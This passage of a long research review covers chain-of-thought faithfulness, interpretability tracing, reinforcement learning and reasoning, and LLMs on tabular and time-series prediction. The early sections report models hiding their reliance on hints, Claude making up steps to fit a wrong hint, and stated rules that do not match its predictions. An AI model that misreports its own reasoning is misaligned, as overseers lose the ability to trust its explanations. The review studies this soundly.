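| Neither | 11.8% |

The chains mentioned the hint in about 88% of cases, much more often than the answers did. But the researchers counted mentions by searching for keywords, so a chain that brought up the professor and then claimed to ignore him would still count. The figures therefore probably overstate how often the chains acknowledged relying on the hint.

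Zhao and colleagues cite other experiments, from 2023, in which models often gave the same answer even after researchers had corrupted or removed some of the steps in the chain. This suggests that the models didn't need those steps, which is plausible for easy questions.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports the opposite result. The researchers inserted into the models' reasoning chains a reason to leave out an expected name, for instance that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted Einstein's. The inserted text influenced the answers, but the models didn't disclose this when they later explained them. How much a chain affects the answer seems to depend on the question.

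### Steps inside the network

A model can also take intermediate steps without writing them down. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the computation inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its method splits the network's activity into features, which are patterns that tend to appear with a particular idea, and maps how some features activate others.

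Researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "say a capital" to produce Austin. To test whether the Texas step mattered, the researchers replaced its features with those for California, and the model answered Sacramento. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a similar test in which researchers asked for the opposite of "small". Replacing the features for "antonym" with those for "synonym" changed the answer from "large" to "little".

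This is stronger evidence of valid steps than any chain of thought, because when the researchers changed a step, the conclusion changed as it should. It is also evidence against the idea that a model that predicts the next token can't make inferences.

The same team studied how Claude writes rhymes. Given a line ending in "grab it", Claude wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for possible rhymes were active before it began the second line, and they shaped the whole line. The Anthropic researchers had expected Claude to write word by word without much forethought and look for a rhyme only at the end. They had set out to show that it didn't plan ahead, so wishful thinking is a less likely explanation for the result.

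*A Implies B* (2024) found similar but not identical circuits in other models (Mistral 7B and two sizes of Gemma 2) when they solved short logic problems without a chain of thought.

These studies cover selected prompts and only a few steps. That fits the theory, since a fixed number of layers can perform a two-step inference but not an arbitrarily long one. For long problems, the model has to do some of the reasoning in the text it writes.

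Tracing also revealed a false chain of thought. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* quotes a passage in which Anthropic describes giving Claude a hard maths problem with an incorrect hint. Claude made up steps to fit the hint, although the same model can infer Austin from Texas in another case.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Guo and colleagues reported that behaviours such as self-verification emerged during reinforcement learning. Other researchers think the model could already produce the same reasoning before this training, but rarely did.

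Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after training by pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. An invented example with two problems shows why k matters:

| | Chance of solving A | Chance of solving B | Average, 1 attempt | Average, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
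| Base model | 2% | 2% | 2% | 99% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful, but it can solve fewer problems than its base model when both get many attempts. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, coding and questions about images. On one set of maths problems, a trained model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine points lower than its base model when each had 128 attempts. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's chains of thought, raised scores for any number of attempts.

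Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, objected that base models often reach the right answer through incorrect reasoning steps. When they counted an attempt only if both the steps and the answer were correct, the trained model did better than the base model for every number of attempts up to 1,024.

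Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read some of the chains themselves. Of the 25 hardest school maths problems that the base model solved at all, 24 had at least one correct chain. Neither paper's result is conclusive, because this sample was small and its problems fairly easy, while Wen and colleagues relied on another LLM, with 8 billion parameters, to judge the chains and checked only some manually.

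Wen and colleagues also give a proof that rewarding right answers makes correct chains more likely. The proof assumes that correct chains lead to right answers more often than incorrect ones do, and that the model gets many attempts at each problem. In the maze experiments, reinforcement learning made valid traces rarer on one type of maze, which is a reason not to rely on the proof.

A problem the model never solves teaches it nothing under this kind of training. The usual algorithm scores each attempt against the others on the same problem:

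advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If all attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, avoided this by showing the model a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 problems near the limit of its ability before each of three rounds of training. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. But the new solution methods may have come from the teacher, which would fit Yue and colleagues' findings on distillation.

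Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, improved models without a teacher. They pre-trained models with 100 million parameters on synthetic maths problems of 2 to 10 operations, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. They counted an attempt as correct only if both the steps and the answer were right. Reinforcement learning on problems of the same length improved only the success rate per attempt. Reinforcement learning on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the models could already sometimes solve, also let them solve problems of up to 20 operations that the base model could not. This difference could explain why studies disagree, since common maths tests resemble material the models have already learned.

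Results on combining skills are also mixed. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models that had mastered two maths skills separately still usually failed when a problem needed both. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025), models learned to write arithmetic expressions that equal a target number, and then used forms of expression they had not seen in training. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning helped models progress from two-part problems to problems with three to five parts, but only if earlier training had included some two-part examples.

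The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that making simple skills more reliable can create a new ability. If a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it will solve the problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model will solve it about 12% of the time, even though it could already do every step before training.

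The tests by Yue, Wen and Cai used models of at most 32 billion parameters. OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the base versions of their strongest models, so outsiders can't check whether the models that proved research theorems gained new abilities from reinforcement learning.

### Two definitions and a comparison with people

If reasoning is defined by its process, it requires valid steps. The evidence is mixed on whether models reason in this sense if the steps must also cause the conclusion. Claude's inference from Dallas to Austin meets that requirement even though the model wrote nothing down, while the steps it made up to fit a hint do not. If reasoning only requires right answers to new problems, AI proofs of open problems have settled much of the question.

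The definition that matters depends on the use. A mathematician can use a checked proof without knowing how the model found it, but someone who reads a chain of thought to learn why a model rejected a loan application needs the written reasons to be the real ones.

People don't always meet the stricter standard either. In a 1977 study, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair on the far right, but they didn't mention its position, and when asked, almost all denied that it had mattered. LLMs can also misdescribe how they reach an answer. *how a llm thinks*, a blog post about the tracing experiments, reports that Claude's explanation of how it added two numbers didn't match the process the researchers had observed. LLMs that predict from tables can also state rules that their predictions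 don't follow.

A false explanation from an LLM doesn't show that LLMs cannot reason, just as the shoppers' false explanations for choosing their stockings don't show that people cannot. But the shoppers were explaining a choice they had already made, whereas a model writes its chain of thought before its answer and can use it to reach that answer. The chain can therefore be part of the reasoning, although the hint experiments show that it can still omit something that influenced the answer.

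## Predicting from tables of numbers

Most of the tasks so far came with their rules. A PDDL file lists every allowed action, and a Lean proof starts from fixed axioms. In tabular prediction, a model has to infer the rule from examples. Each row of a table describes one case, such as a patient, and one column holds the label, which is what the model has to predict:

| Age | Resting pulse | Cholesterol | Heart disease |
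|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | 82 | 7.1 | Yes |
| 38 | 64 | 4.9 | No |
| 55 | 71 | 6.4 | ? |

A model learns from the labelled rows of a table and predicts the labels of the rest. This is classification when the label is a category and regression when it is a number. Banks use these predictions to decide on loans, and hospitals use them to estimate risks. LLMs predict badly once the table has more than a few columns, unless the column names help them or they can run code.

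### Three ways to learn from a table

A decision tree sorts rows with yes-or-no questions, such as "is cholesterol above 6?", and makes one prediction for each resulting group. A single small tree is crude, so gradient boosting adds up hundreds of them and fits each new tree to the errors that the earlier ones left:

F_m(x) = F_{m−1}(x) + η × h_m(x)

Here F_m is the prediction after m trees, h_m is the newest tree and η is a small step size. Suppose four flats of 40, 50, 90 and 100 m² cost 100, 120, 200 and 220 thousand euros. The first prediction for every flat is the average price, 160, which leaves errors of −60, −40, +40 and +60. A tree that splits the flats at 70 m² predicts an error of −50 for the small flats and +50 for the large ones. With η = 0.1, the predictions become 155 and 165, and the next tree predicts the remaining errors.

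A tree checks only whether a value is above or below a threshold, so units and extreme values hardly affect it. In *OmniTabBench*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that boosted trees tend to outperform other methods on datasets with skewed columns, such as incomes, where a few values are very large. The best-known boosted-tree programs are XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. Users have to train new trees for every table, and often tune them by trying many settings and keeping the best.

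TabPFN needs no training on the user's table. It is a transformer, like an LLM, but its developers pretrained it on millions of synthetic tables instead of text. Prior Labs, the company that develops TabPFN, describes in its report *TabPFN-3* (2026) how a program generates these tables. The program draws a random network of causes and effects, fills in the causes with random numbers and computes the effects with randomly chosen formulas. For example, it might draw A at random, set B to sin(A) plus some noise, and set C to "yes" whenever A + B is positive. A and B become the features and C the label. The transformer is given C for some rows and has to predict it for the others. After training on enough such tables, it has learned a general way to infer a table's rules from its rows.

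The user gives TabPFN the labelled and unlabelled rows together, and it predicts by in-context learning, without any change to its weights. TabPFN-3 first condenses each row into a list of numbers. It then compares each new row with all the labelled ones and takes a weighted vote:

P(class c) = the sum of αₙ over all labelled rows n in class c

The weights αₙ add up to 1, and the network gives more weight to labelled rows that it scores as more relevant to the new row. If three labelled rows have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the labels yes, no and yes, the predicted probability of "yes" is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7.

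An LLM can also learn in context. The user pastes in the table as comma-separated text and asks for the missing labels. Unlike boosted trees and TabPFN, an LLM has been trained on text about hearts and cholesterol, so it may make a reasonable guess even without any labelled rows.

### Tables the model already knows

The most thorough test of why LLMs struggle with tables is *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (Garnelo and Czarnecki, August 2026). The study gave Claude Opus 4.6 small classification tables as text files, in which the columns were numbered instead of named. Claude had to predict all the missing labels in one reply, without tools or code. The study also ran eight standard methods, including boosted trees, on the same rows.

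Many of the tables that researchers use as tests have been online for decades, labels included. Garnelo and Czarnecki therefore first tested for memorisation on 19 datasets. They removed every row of one class from the training data, then asked for the labels of those rows. A method that learns only from the rows it gets can't predict a label it has never seen, so it should score zero, and all eight standard methods did. Claude recovered almost all the labels in two famous datasets, on iris flowers and breast cancer, and many of those in two others, on wine and banknotes. Garnelo and Czarnecki dropped these four datasets and another four on which no standard method beat guessing, which left 11.

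The probe may overstate memorisation. Claude could have guessed that the test rows belonged to a missing class because they looked unlike the training rows, especially as the prompt mentioned classes 0 and 1. Garnelo and Czarnecki may therefore have excluded some tables that Claude could predict without relying on memorised data, though excluding them was still the safer choice.

Memorisation has misled researchers before. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of specialised and general models, reports contamination in four of eight widely used tabular benchmarks. It also describes Tabula-8B, an LLM fine-tuned on tables, whose developers reported that it beat XGBoost and TabPFN by 5 to 15 points. Later work found test data in Tabula-8B's training set, and showed that the same base model reached 92.2% of its average accuracy when trained to follow instructions but not on any tables.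 TabPFN-3 can't have memorised real labels in this way because its training tables are synthetic, but its developers could still adjust how they generate tables after seeing benchmark results.

### Why wide tables defeat an LLM

Some datasets are harder than others, so Garnelo and Czarnecki put all results on a common scale:

score = (accuracy − majority accuracy) / (best baseline accuracy − majority accuracy)

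The majority accuracy is what a method gets by always predicting the most common label. If that is 60%, the best standard method gets 90%, and the LLM gets 66%, then the LLM's score is (66 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.2, meaning its gain over the majority accuracy is a fifth of the best standard method's. Claude averaged 0.42 over the 11 datasets.

Garnelo and Czarnecki tried five explanations for this and rejected four:

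| Suspected cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Classes overlap | Move one class away from the other in five steps | Claude scored about 0.4 even with no overlap, while the other methods succeeded |
| Text hides the columns | Add the right answer as an extra column beside up to 60 others | Claude found and copied it almost every time |
| Numbers are too long | Round them to 1, 4 or 8 decimal places | No change |
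| Too many rows to label at once | Ask for all test rows, half of them or a quarter | Scores of 0.42, 0.41 and 0.41 |

The fifth suspect was the number of columns. A fair test can't simply compare narrow tables with wide ones, because they differ in other ways too. Garnelo and Czarnecki therefore used random projections, which replace the original columns with new ones. Each new column is a weighted sum of all the old ones, with random weights:

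new columnⱼ = r₁ⱼ × column₁ + r₂ⱼ × column₂ + … + r_Dⱼ × column_D

From a table with 60 columns, researchers made versions with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 60 columns. A version with more columns keeps more of the original information, so a good method should do at least as well on it as on a version with fewer. All eight standard methods did, but Claude's score fell by an average of 0.009 for each added column. With about 16 or more columns, Claude did no better on most datasets than always guessing the most common label.

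They repeated this with 20 synthetic datasets, which brought the total to 31. Each began with two columns that place points in a simple pattern, such as circles or stripes, and the projection turned these into as many as 64. The extra columns added no information. If the original columns are u and v, the new ones might be 0.3u + 0.8v, 0.9u + 0.1v and so on, and any two of them are normally enough to work out u and v. Claude's score still fell quickly. In the first set of results, the trend varied a lot between datasets. This second set is stronger evidence because only the number of columns changed.

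One possible reason is the amount of arithmetic. Comparing 40 new rows with 160 labelled ones over 16 columns takes 102,400 subtractions. Claude could write at most 16,000 tokens and had 60 seconds, so it had to do most of the comparing inside the network, which has a fixed number of layers. Asking for fewer rows at a time didn't help, but even a quarter of those subtractions would have been too many to write out. Garnelo and Czarnecki themselves leave the cause open.

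On datasets with two columns, Claude mostly gave a point the same label as the nearest labelled points. A Gaussian process, a standard method that works this way, matched Claude's labels on 91.6% of points. On the 11 wider datasets, the closest of 252 versions of standard methods matched only 64.8% of Claude's predictions. Randomly replacing some of the standard methods' predictions with the most common label raised the match by less than one percentage point, so Claude wasn't just using a standard method and defaulting to the most common label more often as tables got wider.

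Claude's explanations were little help. On the 20 two-column tasks, Garnelo and Czarnecki asked Claude for a rule as well as predictions, and drew the class boundary that the rule implied.

| | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Predictions and rule both fit the data | 6 |
| Predictions fit, rule doesn't | 4 |
| Neither fits | 10 |

In the four tasks in the middle row, Claude's stated rule would have given different predictions from the ones Claude made, so Claude can't have reached them by following that rule. Garnelo and Czarnecki judged the fit by eye, and the sample is small.

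The experiments have limits. Claude was the only LLM tested on wide tables. Garnelo and Czarnecki tested Qwen3-235B only on the two-column tasks, where it also behaved like a distance-based method. The threshold of about 16 columns applies to projected data, in which every column is a mixture. An LLM might cope with more columns in an ordinary table, where one or two may predict well by themselves. Garnelo and Czarnecki also have a stake in the result, because they wrote the white paper for Nexus, a foundation model for tables.

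The ban on code matters most in practice, because an LLM that can run programs can train boosted trees on the table instead of predicting the labels itself. Without code, large tables are too long for an LLM to process. Garnelo and Czarnecki estimate that a table with 100,000 rows and 20 columns would take about 16 million tokens, well over Claude's limit of one million. Processing it once would cost about $80 at Claude's list price.

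### Few labels and meaningful names

LLMs do much better when there are hardly any labelled rows and the columns have meaningful names. With four labelled patients, boosted trees can learn almost nothing, but an LLM has already learned from its training text that smoking and high cholesterol are bad for the heart.

In an early demonstration, TabLLM (Stefan Hegselmann and colleagues, 2023) turned each table row into text and fine-tuned an LLM on a handful of labelled examples. Ihlamur, Griffin and Chen (2026) report in *PHBench* that it beat boosted trees on medical data when the column names were informative. According to *The Illusion of Replacement*, the advantage is narrow, and boosted trees overtake LLMs as the number of labelled examples grows, at much lower cost.

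Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Even Need More Data?*, measured how many labelled examples an LLM's background knowledge is equivalent to. They tested five LLMs on 32 real datasets with two classes each. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

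OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.71–0.72 with no labelled rows, while TabPFN-3 Plus, a commercial version of TabPFN-3, averaged 0.73–0.75 with 16. (The paper gives slightly different averages in different places.) Without column names or a description of the task, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.625 on the 24 older datasets. Adding the column names raised its score to 0.682, and adding the description too raised it to about 0.73.

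More labelled rows soon stopped helping the LLMs. GPT-4o-mini gained 0.038 from the first four examples and only 0.018 between 8 and 64. TabPFN-3 Plus kept improving:

| Labelled rows | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of TabPFN-3 Plus | 0.696 | 0.721 | 0.772 | 0.814 | 0.845 |

The scores obtained without labels are probably somewhat too high. Grushina and colleagues replaced any AUC below 0.5 with 1 minus the AUC, reasoning that a user could reverse the ranking, but a user without labels can't know that it needs reversing. They did the same for TabPFN, but the change matters most for scores near 0.5, which are more common when a model has no labels to learn from.

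Memorisation is a smaller worry here. Eight of the datasets came out after October 2024, too late for most of the LLMs to have seen them. The LLMs scored lower on these than on the older ones, but TabPFN-3 Plus did too, which suggests the new datasets were simply harder.

The LLMs' lead was clearest on tables that include free text, such as product reviews. On eight such datasets, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.677 without labelled examples, while CatBoost scored 0.578 with 16. The LLMs in this study are small or fairly old, so the best models of late 2026 may have more knowledge to draw on, but that may not help when a table contains only numbers. Ihlamur and colleagues used three Gemini models to predict which start-ups would raise a large funding round, giving them launch statistics but not the products' names or descriptions. All three ranked the start-ups less accurately than a simple statistical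 model, and the most capable Gemini did worst. The comparison favoured the statistical model, which was trained on about 47,000 labelled launches, while the LLMs were given none.

### TabPFN against tuned trees

When a table has thousands of labelled rows, the main competitors are specialised models, and their results depend heavily on the datasets. Jiang and colleagues compared untuned models on 1,815 public datasets small enough for TabPFN v2, a version from 2025. TabPFN did best on 34.5% of them, neural networks trained on the table itself on 33.9%, and boosted trees on 31.6%. But the comparison included several of these networks and three tree programs, and only one TabPFN model, so the other two groups had more chances to win. TabPFN had the best average rank of any single model.

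Later versions of TabPFN accept much larger tables. The first version was built for 1,000 rows, v2 for 10,000 and TabPFN-2.5 for 100,000. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3, released in May 2026, handles a million rows with up to 200 columns. On 13 datasets with between 100,000 and a million training rows, it beat boosted trees tuned for eight hours, using a single pass over the data. Prior Labs ran this test itself, on datasets it chose.

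*Beyond IID* (2026) came to a less favourable conclusion after comparing 11 models on BeyondArena, a new collection of 142 datasets hand-picked from 1,128. In IID data, the test rows are a random sample of the same pool as the training rows. BeyondArena also has temporal tasks, where the test rows come from a later period, and grouped tasks, where they come from sources that are missing from the training data. A hospital that buys a model trained on other hospitals' patients faces a grouped task. If researchers split such data at random, patients from the same hospital end up in both the training and test data, which makes the test too easy.

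The ratings below use Elo, a system from chess, with untuned XGBoost fixed at 1000. Times are in seconds per 1,000 rows.

| Model | Type | Elo | Training time | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP, tuned | Neural network trained on the table | 1283 | 1,317 | 14.5 |
| TabPFN-2.6 | Foundation model | 1224 | 25 | 2.4 |
| CatBoost, tuned | Boosted trees | 1208 | 426 | 1.1 |
| TabICLv2 | Foundation model | 1205 | 11 | 2.4 |
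| XGBoost, untuned | Boosted trees | 1000 | 7 | 1.4 |

RealMLP's 59-point lead over TabPFN-2.6 means it wins about 58% of the time. Each tuned model in the table also combines the predictions of several versions of itself. The tree-based models ran on ordinary processors and the others on graphics chips, so the times are only roughly comparable.

The table is unfair to TabPFN-2.6 on the 22 largest datasets. The model can't handle more than 100,000 training rows, so the researchers gave it the score of an untuned random forest, an older tree method, on those datasets. On the other 120, the foundation models matched or beat the tuned models in most categories. The researchers also tested TabPFN-3 on the 22 largest datasets. It could run on all of them but fell far behind the tuned traditional models.

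A statistical analysis separated the effects of dataset size, type of task and other properties. Having more than 100,000 training rows worsened the rank of the best foundation model by about 8 places out of 28, and a grouped task worsened it by about 6. Temporal tasks made no clear difference once the analysis took size into account. The result for grouped tasks may be partly due to how the researchers prepared the data, because TabPFN-2.6 improved substantially when they skipped that preparation.

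The Prior Labs and BeyondArena results can both be right, because they come from different datasets. Prior Labs limited its test to tables with at most 200 columns, while at least seven of BeyondArena's 22 largest tables have more, up to 988. Prior Labs warns that TabPFN-3 may lose information when a table has both very many rows and very many columns, because it condenses each row before comparing it with the others. Prior Labs also compared TabPFN-3 mainly with boosted trees, whereas BeyondArena also included tuned neural networks such as RealMLP, which gained a lot from tuning. Both tests are small, with 13 and 22 datasets respectively, so a few unusual datasets could change the ranking.

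Neither test is fully independent. *Beyond IID* has several authors who work at Prior Labs, including two who helped to develop TabPFN-3. Its unfavourable result on large tables is more credible because they had no commercial reason to want it. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) also found mixed results on eight medical datasets. TabPFN-3 scored slightly higher than XGBoost on small datasets such as diabetes (0.842 against 0.828), but lower on two from intensive care, MIMIC (0.792 against 0.819) and eICU (0.759 against 0.792).

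These comparisons may soon be out of date. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a newer version of TabPFN from September, and Google has released a rival called TabFM. For a table of ordinary size, it is easy to test both TabPFN and boosted trees, because TabPFN needs no tuning and untuned boosted trees train quickly. A user can hide some of the labelled rows, run both and keep whichever predicts the hidden labels better.

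## Forecasting numerical time series

A time series is a set of measurements in time order, such as a country's electricity demand every hour or a shop's sales every day. A forecaster uses the values up to now to predict the next ones, over a period called the horizon. Statisticians have done this for a century with short formulas.

LLMs have added little to numerical forecasting unless useful text comes with the numbers. Their results are easy to confuse with those of foundation models pretrained on time series, which were barely competitive in 2024 and now lead the main benchmarks. These pretrained models still lose to task-specific models on some problems.

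### Scoring a forecast

An error of 50 is large for a bakery and negligible for a national power grid. To compare errors across series, researchers often use the mean absolute scaled error (MASE):

MASE = (average of |actual − forecast| over the horizon) / (average of |yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ| over the history)

Here yₜ is the value at time t and m is the length of a season, for example 24 for hourly data with a daily pattern. The denominator is the typical error of the "seasonal naive" method, which repeats the value from one season earlier. If the data has no seasonal pattern, m is 1.

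Suppose a bakery sold 100, 104, 102 and 108 loaves on the last four days. The daily changes were 4, 2 and 6 in size, with an average of 4. A model forecasts 110, 111 and 112 for the next three days, and the bakery sells 109, 114 and 110. The errors are 1, 3 and 2, with an average of 2, so the MASE is 2/4 = 0.5. Because the denominator measures errors only one day ahead, a MASE above 1 on a long horizon need not mean a bad forecast.

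The baker may also want to know the 90% quantile, the number of loaves that would be enough on nine days out of ten. If a model forecasts 120, the penalty is 0.9 for every loaf sold above 120 or 0.1 for every loaf below. Sales of 130 give a penalty of 9, and sales of 110 give a penalty of 1. With these weights, the average penalty is lowest when sales exceed the forecast one time in ten. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) averages such penalties over many quantiles, and lower is better.

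### Sending numbers through an LLM

Text and time series are both sequences, so researchers thought an LLM's skill at continuing text might carry over to time series. Time-LLM, a well-known system of this kind, cuts the series into patches, short runs of consecutive values. A small trainable network turns each patch into a mixture of the LLM's word representations. The system adds a summary of the series and passes everything through Meta's LLaMA, whose weights stay unchanged. Another trainable layer then turns LLaMA's output into a forecast, so the LLM never writes numbers as text.

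OneFitsAll does much the same with the older GPT-2 and adjusts a few of its weights. CALF, also based on GPT-2, trains two branches together. One stays close to the word representations, while the other learns from the numbers and produces the forecast.

Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, tested whether the LLM contributes anything to these three systems. For each system, they made one version without the LLM, one that replaced it with a single attention layer, and one that replaced it with a single transformer block, leaving the rest unchanged. They trained all versions on 13 datasets, including electricity use, traffic, weather and flu cases, and measured absolute and squared errors, which gives 26 comparisons per system.

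| | Time-LLM | OneFitsAll | CALF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original was the best of the four versions | 0 of 26 | 7 of 26 | 4 of 26 |
| Original had a lower absolute error than the version with no LLM | 5 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Training time on weather data, with the LLM | 3,003 minutes | 152 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Training time on weather data, without it | 1.9 minutes | 16 minutes | 2.3 minutes |

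The top row makes the LLMs look worse than they were, because even if all four versions were equally good, the original would come first only about a quarter of the time, or six or seven times in 26. OneFitsAll's result is what one would expect if its LLM made no difference. The evidence that an LLM did harm is stronger for Time-LLM, although most of the differences in accuracy were small. The LLMs also needed much more computation, and Time-LLM took 28 times as long as its stripped-down versions to produce a forecast.

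Tan and colleagues also tested whether pretraining on text mattered by replacing the weights of CALF's GPT-2 with random numbers and then either training the network on the time series or leaving it untrained. Over eight datasets and two error measures, a version with pretrained weights did best in eight cases and one with random weights did best in the other eight. Using an LLM did not help much either when the systems had only a tenth of the training data. Time-LLM did about as well as its LLM-free version, and CALF did better without its LLM in 12 of 14 cases.

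Shuffling the past values did not consistently hurt the original systems more than their simpler versions, as it should have if LLMs brought a special understanding of order. On hourly data from electricity transformers, shuffling raised Time-LLM's error by 52% and those of its simpler versions by 50–56%. On flu data, it raised Time-LLM's error by 99% and those of its simpler versions by 73–77%, but that dataset has only 966 time steps and the other two systems showed no such pattern.

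Tan and colleagues traced most of the accuracy to the patches. A model with patches and one attention layer produced forecasts about as accurate as those of the LLM-based systems.

Tan and colleagues tested only three systems, built on GPT-2 and an early LLaMA, and only on forecasting from numbers at regular intervals. Their study can't rule out that a much stronger LLM would help, and they say they don't want to imply that LLMs will never be useful for time series. They expected LLMs to be more useful for tasks that combine time series with text.

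### When text adds information

An LLM should be most useful in forecasting when text contains information missing from the numbers, such as a shop owner's email about closing for repairs next week. Yet many systems that combine text and numbers have failed to beat systems that use numbers alone. Zheng, Marcotte and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Modality Gap in Context-Aided Forecasting*, suspected that the text in the usual datasets, often news articles matched to a series by date, contained little useful information.

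They therefore had an LLM write the text. They gave it both the past and the future of a real series, and it described a plausible scenario that would help predict the change without stating the future values. For the test set, they had GPT-5.2 forecast each series with and without the text, and kept only the 904 cases where the text improved the forecast. They also trained their own model, DoubleCast, which adds a text-reading LLM to Chronos, Amazon's first pretrained time-series model.

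| Forecaster | Uses the text | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, hard cases | CRPS, easy cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, by prompt | Yes | 0.217 | 0.212 | 0.223 |
| DoubleCast | Yes | 0.231 | 0.251 | 0.204 |
| Chronos | No | 0.278 | 0.304 | 0.247 |
| Qwen3-14B, by prompt | Yes | 0.296 | 0.277 | 0.319 |
| Time-LLM, retrained with the text | Yes | 0.501 | 0.428 | 0.587 |

Both leading models used the text to beat Chronos. When Zheng and colleagues gave DoubleCast the text for a different series, its error rose by 26.5%, so it was using the text and not just benefiting from extra training. Time-LLM's error fell slightly when they swapped its text and by 8% when they removed it. This supports Tan and colleagues' doubts about Time-LLM in particular, but the other two results show that LLMs can contribute.

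The size of the advantage is less certain. GPT-5.2 had helped choose the cases, and a case counted as hard if Chronos had done badly on it, which puts Chronos at a disadvantage. On the easy cases, GPT-5.2 beat Chronos only 47% of the time, even with text known to be useful. Adding the text made forecasts worse in the cases GPT-5.2 had rejected, so a user might do better to leave out an irrelevant news feed.

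The artificial text was also written with knowledge of the future, so it is better than any text a real forecaster will get. On three real datasets with accompanying text, DoubleCast trained only on artificial text had errors about 1–5% lower than Chronos on two and clearly higher on the third. Further training on the real data removed most of the excess error on the third. Zheng and colleagues treat the artificial cases as a test of whether models can use text at all.

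Another approach is to train one model on both text and time series from the start. Quinlan, Levasseur and colleagues (2026) did this in *Chronicle*, using a small transformer with 324 million parameters. With a trained output layer, it did better on average across nine subjects, from farming to traffic, than a dozen systems that join a separate text model to a time-series model. All the systems read the text, so the comparison shows how well they combined it with the time series, but not how much the text added. Without the text, Chronicle forecast poorly, perhaps because only 8% of its training was on time series.

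### How TimesFM and Chronos-2 work

Models pretrained on time series use the transformer architecture but learn from numerical data instead of text. Of the two leading examples, Google's TimesFM-2.5, released in September 2025, is closer to an LLM. It has about 200 million parameters and generates a forecast patch by patch, as an LLM generates text token by token. *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (Laglil, Pracca and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model's output patches are longer than its input patches, so it needs fewer rounds to produce a forecast and its errors have fewer chances to compound. For each future time step, the model predicts nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%.

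Many forecasts also depend on covariates, which are other series that carry information about the target, as temperature does for ice-cream sales. TimesFM-2.5 cannot take covariates directly, so a separate program fits a straight-line relationship between the covariates and TimesFM's errors on past data, then uses it to correct the forecast.

Amazon's Chronos-2, from October 2025, fills in blanks instead. Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026), in *Chronos-2*, describe the steps. The model rescales each series by its past values, cuts it into patches and adds blank patches for the future. If the user already knows some future values, such as a weather forecast or the dates of holidays, these go in place of the blanks. The network, with 120 million parameters, then alternates between two kinds of attention:

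- Time attention compares patches within one series, so the model can find that Saturdays resemble earlier Saturdays.
- Group attention compares related series at the same position in time, so it can find that sales rise with temperature.

It uses up to 8,192 past steps to predict 21 quantiles for every blank at once, up to 1,024 steps ahead. Like TabPFN, it learns the relationships in context.

Few public datasets contain many related series, so Amazon's researchers generated their own. They created simple series with random trends, cycles and noise, then combined them using random formulas. Some formulas link values at the same time step, such as B = 0.8A + noise. Others include a delay, so that B today depends on A three days ago. After enough training on this data, the model should recognise similar relationships in real series.

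### Tuned specialists in three fields

In *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025), Xu, Gupta and colleagues asked whether this pretraining is worthwhile. They had noticed that many papers compared new foundation models only with each other or with weak task-specific models. In their own comparisons, which covered genomics, satellite images and time series, they tuned the task-specific models as carefully as a competent user would.

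For genomics and satellite images they started from standard image-recognition networks. An automatic search adjusted how wide a stretch of the input each layer looks at, and a second search chose the training settings. For time series they used autoregression, a method about a hundred years old that predicts the next value as a weighted sum of earlier ones:

yₜ = c + w₁yₜ₋₁ + w₂yₜ₋₂ + … + w₅₁₂yₜ₋₅₁₂

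This has 513 adjustable numbers, the 512 weights and the constant c.

| Field | Tasks | Measure | Tuned task-specific model | Best foundation model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genomics | 18 | Average score, higher is better | 0.761 | 0.725 |
| Satellite images | 9 | Average score, higher is better | 77.85 | 78.80 |
| Time series | 28 | Average error, lower is better | 0.551 | 0.538 |

The specialists won clearly only in genomics. In time series, a small foundation model called TTM was about 2% more accurate than the tuned autoregression, so the paper's statement that autoregression "matches or outperforms" every open model is slightly too strong. But the autoregression matched or beat most of the others, and tuning and training it took less than a third of the time needed to fine-tune any foundation model once.

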